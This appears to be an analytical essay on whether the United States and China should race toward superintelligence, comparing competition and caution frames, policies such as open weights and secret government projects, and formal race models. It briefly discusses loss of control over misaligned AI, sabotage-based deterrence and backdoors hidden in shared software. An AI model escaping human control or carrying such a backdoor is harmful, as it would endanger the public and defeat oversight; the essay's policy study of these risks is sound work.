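If all this is right, the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so it wouldn't need perfect verification.

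This argument depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 11, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Competition-minded analysts would probably give it a high value, since a country racing alone would face less pressure to cut corners. In reply, Katzke and Futerman have to argue that war, loss of control and tyranny remain likely enough to spoil even an uncontested win. They make a decent case that these dangers exist, but they don't measure them.

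They also admit that a government may build superintelligence even if doing so endangers all humanity. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. It will make the opposite choice if holding back would bring the chance of China building one below 10%, so the decision depends heavily on whether restraint by one country leads to restraint by the other.

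### If AI is powerful but not decisive

Katzke and Futerman also consider a scenario in which AI spreads gradually through the economy, as industrial technology did. Other countries could then roughly keep up, and reaching the frontier first would not bring a decisive advantage. They see no case for a race to superintelligence in this scenario, although a country might still want a general lead in technology.

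The harder case lies in between, where the leader gets better cyberweapons and faster growth but cannot disarm a nuclear power. The gains from winning are then smaller, and so are the dangers. A rival that expects a setback has less reason to attack than one that expects subjugation. Capabilities could grow more gradually, which would leave more time to fix control methods. And the people running the system would find it harder to overpower their own country. Racing might still be unwise, but it would be a gamble whose gains might outweigh the added risk, rather than self-defeating in Katzke and Futerman's sense. Much American policy, including the AI Action Plan, seeks broad dominance in AI rather than a single decisive breakthrough, so their argument applies more to Aschenbrenner's position than to the White House's.

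Some of the dangers would remain even if AI gave no country a decisive advantage. AI could do enormous damage without defeating an army, and the risk of war depends on what governments believe. A government that wrongly expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage could attack to prevent it.

The reasons for racing are also weaker if AI isn't decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is then much less frightening, because the losers can't be dominated and may catch up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find in a formal model that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks.

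### Can talk of a race start one?

People worried that talk of an AI race was itself dangerous before the current rivalry began. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described safety as a collective action problem among companies. All companies may gain if everyone develops AI responsibly, but competition weakens each one's incentive to do its part. They left open how far this would apply to governments.

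Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a race between governments could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If one country races, the other may conclude that it must race too to avoid domination. It may also decide that mutual restraint was never possible and stop looking for it. In mid-2025 they thought no such race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download.

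In 2026, Rendall and colleagues were still sceptical of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They add that Washington's looser chip controls don't fit a consistent racing strategy either.

This evidence is stronger for the claim that Americans exaggerate than for the claim that their exaggeration changes Chinese decisions. Public statements also wouldn't reveal a secret Chinese programme. Some public signs do suggest that Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu is closer to what the theory predicts, but he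 was describing rivalry between companies.

If the theory is right, moving faster and putting pressure on a rival look bad for the same reason. Cutting safety rules to go faster leaves less time and pushes the other side to hurry. Pressure worsens the security dilemma and gives the rival's scientists less reason to share what they know about safety. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

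They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead over China and then use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then pressure or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

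### What if misalignment turns out to be manageable?

Karnofsky noted that the case for caution weakens if advanced AI is easy to control. Some people also think racing could help safety, because researchers learn more from studying capable models than weak ones, and capable models can do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to align its more powerful successors, and Google DeepMind similarly hopes AI will help people oversee other AI.

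Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety research may need frontier models. But that is a reason to build a capable model and take time to study it, whereas a race pushes developers on to the next one. They also think it is unwise to bet on control being easy when nobody knows how much work it will take. That is sensible, but it supports extra caution more clearly than a long halt. If evidence built up that control was easy, the case against racing would have to rest mainly on the risks of war and abuse of power, which many competition-minded analysts believe an American lead would reduce.

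### The costs of delay

Waiting also has a downside, because everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to people who say that building it will kill everyone: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

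A simple calculation shows why Bostrom can tolerate so much risk. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 with it. Counting only years of life, that person would break even by accepting a 90% chance of immediate death to get it. Bostrom's more careful models allow for safety progress, for people caring less about the distant future, and for each extra year being worth less than the one before. He still finds that high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

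Bostrom's result depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist. In his post introducing the paper, he said that he had set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Anyone who also cares about future generations will consider extinction a much greater loss. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

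For many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, however, the best plan was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, as Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reports. A country with a rival close behind would find it very hard to pause. Not all safety-minded analysts want to stop for good. The AI Futures Project's proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), while making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

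Delay could also be dangerous for international relations. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagreed about whether the main danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could stabilise relations between states by bringing clarity sooner. That might happen if it became clear that neither side had a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that a state might attack if it saw that its rival was about to gain one.

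### A rival that keeps racing

The formal model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports the worry that China would take advantage of American restraint. They argue that pausing can serve a state's own interests if the state is worried enough about losing control, but they also describe cases where restraint fails. The leading state may pause while a rival less worried about disaster tries to overtake it. Restraint is also hardest when the two sides are nearly level, which is how several assessments describe American and Chinese models. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is another of the seven, so the paper isn't an independent check on his other two papers.

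Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because each country's behaviour affects the other's. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify restraint. In one version of their payoffs, a country gets 3 points if both hold back and 3 if it races alone. If its rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

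Safety-minded analysts look to deterrence and to agreements with verification and penalties, which would make cheating less attractive. Under one deterrence proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. This requires very little trust. But if data centres became too secure for sabotage or cyberattacks, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a government could order one because it wrongly suspected a secret project. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let developers do without giant data centres, so deterrence might work only for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this kind of deterrence would be less likely than a race to lead to nuclear war.

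Some safety work doesn't depend on a rival's good behaviour. No government wants another country to lose control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country which finds a way to align AI should share it. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow orders reliably could also make a rival's military AI more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead a better weapon. A wary government would find it easier to share ways of detecting dangerous AI behaviour.

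## Which policies help under one frame and do harm under the other?

Karnofsky claims that the same action can look helpful in one frame and harmful in the other. The table sets out four policies that fit this description. Sometimes people agree about what a policy would do and disagree only about whether they want it. More often they also disagree about a fact, such as how much a safety rule slows a company down. Export controls and one-sided slowdowns can also either help or do harm, depending largely on how big the American lead is.

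| Policy | Competition frame | Caution frame | What the disagreement turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing domestic safety rules | Helps, because companies release better models sooner | Harms, because they test less and safety research falls behind | How much the rules slow developers, and how much danger they prevent |
| Publishing model weights | Helps if the world builds on your models, harms if rivals gain more | Harms, because nobody can recall a dangerous model, though researchers can study it | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open access |
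| Sharing safety research and tests with a rival | Harms, because the rival's AI improves | Helps, because accidents anywhere become less likely | Whether safety knowledge also makes AI more capable |
| A secret government AI project | Helps, because it pools resources and guards secrets | Harms, because it avoids outside checks and frightens rivals | Whether it would stay secret, and whether its leaders would stop in time |

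### Removing safety rules to gain speed

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under this reasoning, a country can drop its safeguards, win the race, and then write new rules from a position of strength.

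Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that national security matters but argues that the policy fails anyway. It works only if a lead gained through speed lasts, the rules slow companies down considerably, and the speed adds more to a country's security than the missing safeguards take away. He rejects all three assumptions. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, as evidence that a lead doesn't last. To argue that rules don't slow companies much, he draws on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

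That research is a weak guide to AI, because a car maker has years to adapt to an emissions standard, while AI companies can overtake one another within months. China is a closer comparison. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, which fits Abiri's claim that Beijing makes a similar bargain. But they kept compulsory security assessments and filings on algorithms, and Chinese companies still narrowed the gap with American ones. Much of what the rules cover is political content, so this is only modest evidence that companies could do serious safety testing without falling behind.

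The speed gained by dropping a rule also varies a lot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. It never required any particular test, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous. Rescinding it saved companies some paperwork, which is unlikely to have produced much of a lead. It probably did little direct harm to safety either, although the government lost a source of warning.

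The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, is meant to satisfy both frames. It would stop states from regulating how companies build frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that one sponsor, Erin Houchin, said a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the United States fall behind China. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the limit on state regulation and the auditing duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In the caution frame, the bill is a gain only if the federal duties prevent more danger than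 the state laws they replace.

Rules are hardest to judge when they cause significant delay but also remove significant danger. People in both frames should favor a rule that catches a dangerous flaw with a week's delay, and oppose one that takes six months and catches nothing.

### A break-even calculation

In those cases the answer depends partly on how bad someone thinks a rival's lead would be compared with a catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country that holds back has a 60% chance of leading in advanced AI and faces a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it races, its chance of leading rises to 85% and the chance of catastrophe to 10%.

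Racing then cuts the chance that a rival leads from 40% to 15%, which is 25 percentage points, and adds 5 points to the chance of catastrophe. Let R be the loss if a rival leads and C the loss from a catastrophe, and assume that the two losses simply add:

- Expected loss from holding back: 0.40R + 0.05C
- Expected loss from racing: 0.15R + 0.10C

Racing has the smaller expected loss when 0.25R is greater than 0.05C, which means that a rival's lead (R) is more than one fifth as bad as a catastrophe (C).

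Two people can agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to race. Suppose both count a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The first counts a rival's lead as a loss of 30, and expects to lose 17 by holding back and 14.5 by racing, so they should race. The second counts a rival's lead as a loss of 10, and expects to lose 9 by holding back and 11.5 by racing, so they should hold back.

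If racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 15% instead of 10%, and the other inputs stay the same, the break-even point doubles to two fifths. The person who put a rival's lead at 30 now expects to lose 19.5 by racing and 17 by holding back. They should therefore favor holding back, even though their opinion of the rival hasn't changed.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the rival's response. If the rival speeds up too, and racing raises the country's chance of leading only from 60% to 65%, racing is worthwhile only if a rival's lead would be worse than a catastrophe. The calculation also omits the possibility that one country would be more careful than the other once it was ahead. If the rival is more reckless, the country's lead would itself make catastrophe less likely, which favours racing.

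The break-even calculation counts a one-month lead the same as a permanent one, and a disaster that kills thousands the same as extinction. It leaves out war, domestic abuse of power, the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, and the interests of other countries, which would share in a catastrophe but not in the lead. It also assumes that the losses can be added together, but this matters much less. If a catastrophe made it irrelevant who had been leading, and the two chances were independent, the break-even point would move only from 20% to about 20.4%.

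The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs. The specialists in the survey Karnofsky cited disagreed enormously about the danger from misaligned AI, and a much smaller disagreement is enough to reverse the answer about whether a policy helps or does harm.

### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. People within each frame disagree about whether companies should publish them.

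The competition-minded case for open models appears in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed in July by 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. It argues that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, not on any single frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules that penalise open models would leave other countries to lead in them. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) says Chinese companies already make most of the capable open models.

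A critic focused on competition could reply that rivals can download American weights too. Amodei fears a Chinese lead, but he considers that fear unrelated to open release. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he said the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

Amodei's objection to open weights comes from the caution frame. Developers can't monitor how people use a published model, struggle to put guardrails on it, and can never withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes such releases as irreversible. It puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, and Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July that the gap in cyber capabilities is four to seven months. If those gaps hold, a dangerous capability that a company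 guards today could be in a freely downloadable model within a year.

But openness has attractions under the caution frame too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits including outside scrutiny of models, easier research for safety organisations, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. Nvidia and the other signatories similarly argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

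Commercial interests make it harder to know whom to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open models that July, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and David Sacks again suspected regulatory capture. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed the letter supporting open weights. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Cheaper Chinese models put price pressure on both companies, while most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models.

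The underlying factual question is who gains most from access. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal weights, distil a competitor's model or use a foreign release, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software often can't. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

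With Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model after a company decides to withhold its own, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. After one year, there is about a 61% chance that the adversaries have an equivalent and a 50% chance that the defenders do. Publishing the model immediately would raise both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

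But small-time attackers gain nearly the full 100 points from publication, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends on how much damage they do, how well defenders use what they get, and how much it matters that nobody can undo the release. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The rates are assumptions too, and the paper is a preprint.

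Amodei doubts that defenders have the advantage, especially in biology. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting a population from it would take years even in the best case. Software defenders can often respond faster, so open access might help them against hackers but make bioterrorism harder to defend against. The same general-purpose model may be able to help with both software defense and biological weapons, in which case a company that publishes it releases both abilities.

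American restraint also achieves less if Chinese companies keep publishing open models. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most powerful closed models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that customers then looked harder at open models, especially Chinese ones. An order meant to keep American technology from foreigners may therefore have helped American companies' competitors. The article also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Much of that fall probably came before the order, and open models were already gaining customers because they are cheaper.

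Other governments have their own reason to want open weights, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats as a hedge against losing access to closed American models. The paper also notes that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, is meant to run on 64 or more specialised chips, so a government needs hardware as well as the weights. The hardware requirement also limits amateur attackers, because most users would have to use a model of that size through cloud companies, which can check customers and log what they do.

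Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a policy meant to satisfy both frames. American companies would get legal permission to cooperate against security threats, since antitrust law might otherwise stop them. In exchange, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent experts had evaluated the risks. The institute concedes that these models must be both strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

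Testing is the easiest policy to support under both frames, but the White House's voluntary review of advanced models before release has so far covered only closed ones, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Under the caution frame, open models need review more, because a company can still correct a closed model after release. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both kinds of model, and says they would work only if China took part. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that Beijing may now need limits of its own, so Chinese participation may be possible.

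### Sharing safety research with a rival

Helping a rival make its AI safer is close to self-protection in the caution frame, but in the competition frame it may simply give China better AI.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe the risks of joint safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Such research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the country that shares. It might also expose secrets or let a hostile partner hide a backdoor in shared software. Their example of the overlap between safety and capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This makes models both better behaved and better at their tasks.

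The danger of exposing secrets is greatest in tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, because testers may need sensitive knowledge about those weapons and a rival who saw the test could learn from it. General software for running tests carries much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations and shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on than written safety protocols and verification, but they do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas.

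The effect of sharing safety knowledge depends on whether it also makes AI more capable and on what a rival would do with it. China might use a better control method to make its current systems safer, or to deploy stronger systems sooner. A competition-minded official who expects faster deployment will see little point in sharing even a technique that does not itself make AI more capable.

The Great American AI Act reflects that suspicion. It would have the United States form coalitions with like-minded governments on AI standards and cybersecurity practices, and it expressly excludes China. Yet Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American scientists writing about AI safety. Anyone can read what those scientists publish, so a ban on official sharing would mainly affect unpublished work, which is where the sensitive material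 is.

### A secret government project

Security is the main competition-minded argument for moving frontier AI into a government project, apart from pooling money and compute. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. If a lead matters and companies can't protect it, the government has a reason to take over.

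Safety-minded critics think secrecy makes the familiar dangers worse. Outside researchers can't check the project's safety work, and a rival that hears rumours of the project might misjudge how close it is to success and attack. A secret American military model could also alarm Beijing, just as the prospect of a secret Chinese one alarms Amodei and other Americans.

Yet a government project could help under the caution frame. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a national project as a threat to global stability, but adds that a later slowdown would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. If the project's leaders decided that their plan was too dangerous, they could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a case for a project run by the United States and its allies. With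 a clear lead over its adversaries, the project would be under less pressure than companies to deploy systems quickly, and it would have more legitimacy than a private company because several elected governments would run it.

These arguments depend on whether the people in charge would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, wants a board with legal power to block new training runs, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could start. Staff could also appeal anonymously against decisions they thought unsafe. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AI to companies would.

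Such safeguards would help, but secrecy weakens them because nobody outside could tell whether the board was doing its job. A government that set up the project to win would also be reluctant to appoint people likely to halt it. Under the caution frame, someone who expects officials to be more careful than companies can reasonably favour centralising AI. But they seem to have much less reason to want the project's existence kept secret, since a rival can't be reassured by restraint it doesn't know about.

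### Policies that could help under both frames

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes put alignment research first among the work worth doing under either frame. Even if this research failed to make AI safer, it might show how large the danger is. The White House's plan for winning the race included some alignment research.

The main doubt is that safer technology may encourage people to deploy it faster. The invented numbers from the break-even calculation show how this could happen. At the original risks, a government that thinks a rival's lead would be 15% as bad as a catastrophe holds back, because it expects to lose 11 that way and 12.25 by racing. If alignment research halves both risks, to 2.5% for holding back and 5% for racing, the expected losses become 8.5 and 7.25. The government then races, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the same as before the research.

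The government has used all of the added safety to go faster. It considers itself better off because it is now more likely to lead, but people who care only about catastrophe have gained nothing. Researchers use formal race models to study when developers would respond this way. The safety research could also have the opposite effect if it showed governments that the danger was larger than they had thought.

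Securing model weights protects a lead and keeps dangerous models away from people who would remove their safeguards. But it may achieve less than its supporters expect, because adversaries can also get an equivalent model by other routes, such as distillation and foreign releases. Commey's model adds together the rates for the different routes, so if theft accounted for a fifth of the adversaries' baseline rate, stopping it completely would lengthen their average wait from about 12.6 months to 15.8.

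That makes security less useful but not harmful. Deterrence by sabotage raises a more serious doubt, because some measures that keep thieves out of a data centre would also keep out saboteurs, which could leave rivals with a missile strike as their only threat. This risk is speculative, whereas theft is a present danger, so it is more a reason to combine security with communication between rivals than to leave model weights unprotected.

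Incident reporting should let people learn from failures before they become disasters, and it gives security officials early warning of attacks. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. They suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Governments have sped up urgent warnings before. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

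A useful incident report includes what the system did and how, which a rival or an attacker would also like to know. Companies and governments therefore have most reason to keep quiet about the most alarming incidents, and a record full of minor ones could make AI look safer than it is. Penalties for not reporting, like those in the Great American AI Act, can help inside one country, but no one can impose them between rival states, so reports between those states are likely to contain only what the sender is willing to reveal. Reporting also can't help if capabilities jump so suddenly that the first serious incident is itself the catastrophe.

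Research on verification is perhaps the most likely to suit both frames. In the caution frame, it makes agreements to slow down possible. In the competition frame, it protects a country from a rival that signs an agreement and cheats. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for confirming how much compute a training run used are unlikely to make AI more capable, so sharing them gives away little.

But inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also learn about its hardware and security weaknesses. Worse, a country that helps design the checking system could secretly build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make such tricks harder to hide. Even tools without hidden flaws may not be ready in time, because methods for checking compute use are still at an early stage. A government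 that slowed down because it trusted these tools could be the only one keeping the agreement, and might not find out until its rival was ahead.

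## What do formal models say about when a race becomes more dangerous?

The break-even calculation took the chance of catastrophe as given, but that chance depends on how careful the competitors choose to be, and each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Researchers have been building mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. The models are useful for working out which conditions push competitors to take risks and which assumptions lie behind a disagreement. They can't show how dangerous the real race is, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

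### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A disaster is equally bad for everybody.

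A team counts its own safe success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe success as 1 minus the team's enmity. With enmity at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with enmity at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. In the break-even calculation, enmity is R divided by C. It measures how bad a rival's safe victory would be relative to a disaster, which isn't quite the same as hostility. Someone who detests the Chinese government but thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone has low enmity in this sense.

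Suppose there are only two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Let L be the leader's lead in capability, e the enmity and s the leader's safety level. The laggard can do one of two things:

- It can overtake by being less careful. To make up for the lead, its own safety has to be just below s − L, so winning is worth about s − L.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds safely with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard.

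Overtaking is better for the laggard when s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1, because the laggard would undercut a higher level and a lower one would add unnecessary risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it. A level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win.

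Widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Cutting enmity from 0.5 to one third while leaving the lead alone has the same effect. Either change helps on its own, but the two views conflict when one policy changes both the lead and enmity. If export controls widened the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. Because the lead grows by half in this example, the policy makes the race safer only if enmity grows by less than half, to below 0.75.

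In this derivation, only the laggard's enmity affects the danger. If the United States is ahead, the danger depends on how bad China's leaders think a safe American victory would be, and calming American fears of China would not change it. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of offering to share AI's benefits with other countries, provided China's leaders believed the offer.

The formula also assumes that a leader uses its whole advantage for safety. A team in the model gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so once its lead is as large as the laggard's enmity, it takes every precaution. A government that wants the largest possible lead would behave differently, and Rendall and his co-authors raised this doubt about Washington.

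### When a larger lead makes things worse

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard threatens to overtake but never does, because the leader always keeps just enough of an advantage. Real laggards sometimes gamble, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows for this in a model of two states competing over a dangerous technology such as AI weapons.

Their race runs over many rounds and has three levels of knowledge. In each round, a state has some chance of rising to the next level and decides whether to wait or use the technology. A state at the first level has only a crude version that it barely understands. At the second level, it can choose between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. Extra power improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt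 the two states alike. At the third level the technology is safe, which gives both states a reason to wait.

A laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its crude version has little chance of winning. If enmity is high and the crude version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard uses it despite the risk. The leader may then take more risks too, hoping to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same chance of winning from a version it understands better.

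When enmity is high, two evenly matched rivals may both be fairly careful, a rival somewhat behind may be reckless, and one very far behind may give up. On this model, export controls that pushed China from even to slightly behind could make the race more dangerous, while controls that pushed it very far behind could make it safer. Stafford and his co-authors raise a similar problem for other countries considering helping one of the rivals. They suggest that reducing enmity might work better than adjusting the gap, and in their model more enmity never makes a race safer.

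This conflicts with the formula of lead divided by enmity, in which a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because luck can decide who wins in the later model. Its leader might wait or fail, and the laggard's crude version might work first, whereas Armstrong's leader can be sure of winning if it gives up enough safety. Experiments can test whether people who fall behind take more risks.

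### When safer technology leads to more risk

The government in the example, which used all the gains from alignment research to go faster, was doing what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. They worked out when this effect is strong enough to make a disaster more likely than it was before the research.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead of the other. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states use it whenever they can. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds off. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both states use only the weaker version. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Cutting the risk from 16% to 8% would help, since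 both states were already using that version whenever they could.

Safety improvements are more likely to help when rivals are more hostile, because bitter rivals are often already using their most dangerous technology. Sharing safety research therefore does the most good between enemies, though they have the least reason to trust each other with it. It is more likely to backfire between states on moderately good terms.

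Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a small safety advance until they can make the technology much safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which they said major militaries had held back from using for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial fix might be just enough to persuade those militaries to use them. Another option is to work on making weaker versions of a technology safer, so that states choose those instead.

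This advice applies better to a company or government that is holding a system back because it fears the system than to a company that already releases its strongest model as soon as it can. The latter has little room to become more reckless, so safer technology should make it safer.

### Is it safer to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for a two-team race, using two sets of numbers. The spread is the largest possible gap in capability, in the same units as the lead.

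| Chance of disaster | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, spread 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, spread 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners is worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When the teams also know each other's capability, they cut corners if their capabilities are similar. With a wide spread, two teams are more likely to have similar capabilities than to both be weak, so secrecy is safer than openness. With a narrow spread and lower enmity, openness can be safer.

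Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the answer also depends on how decisive a lead is. In their two-state model, the state with the lower score sometimes wins by luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 77% chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the model gives the same formula, lead divided by enmity.

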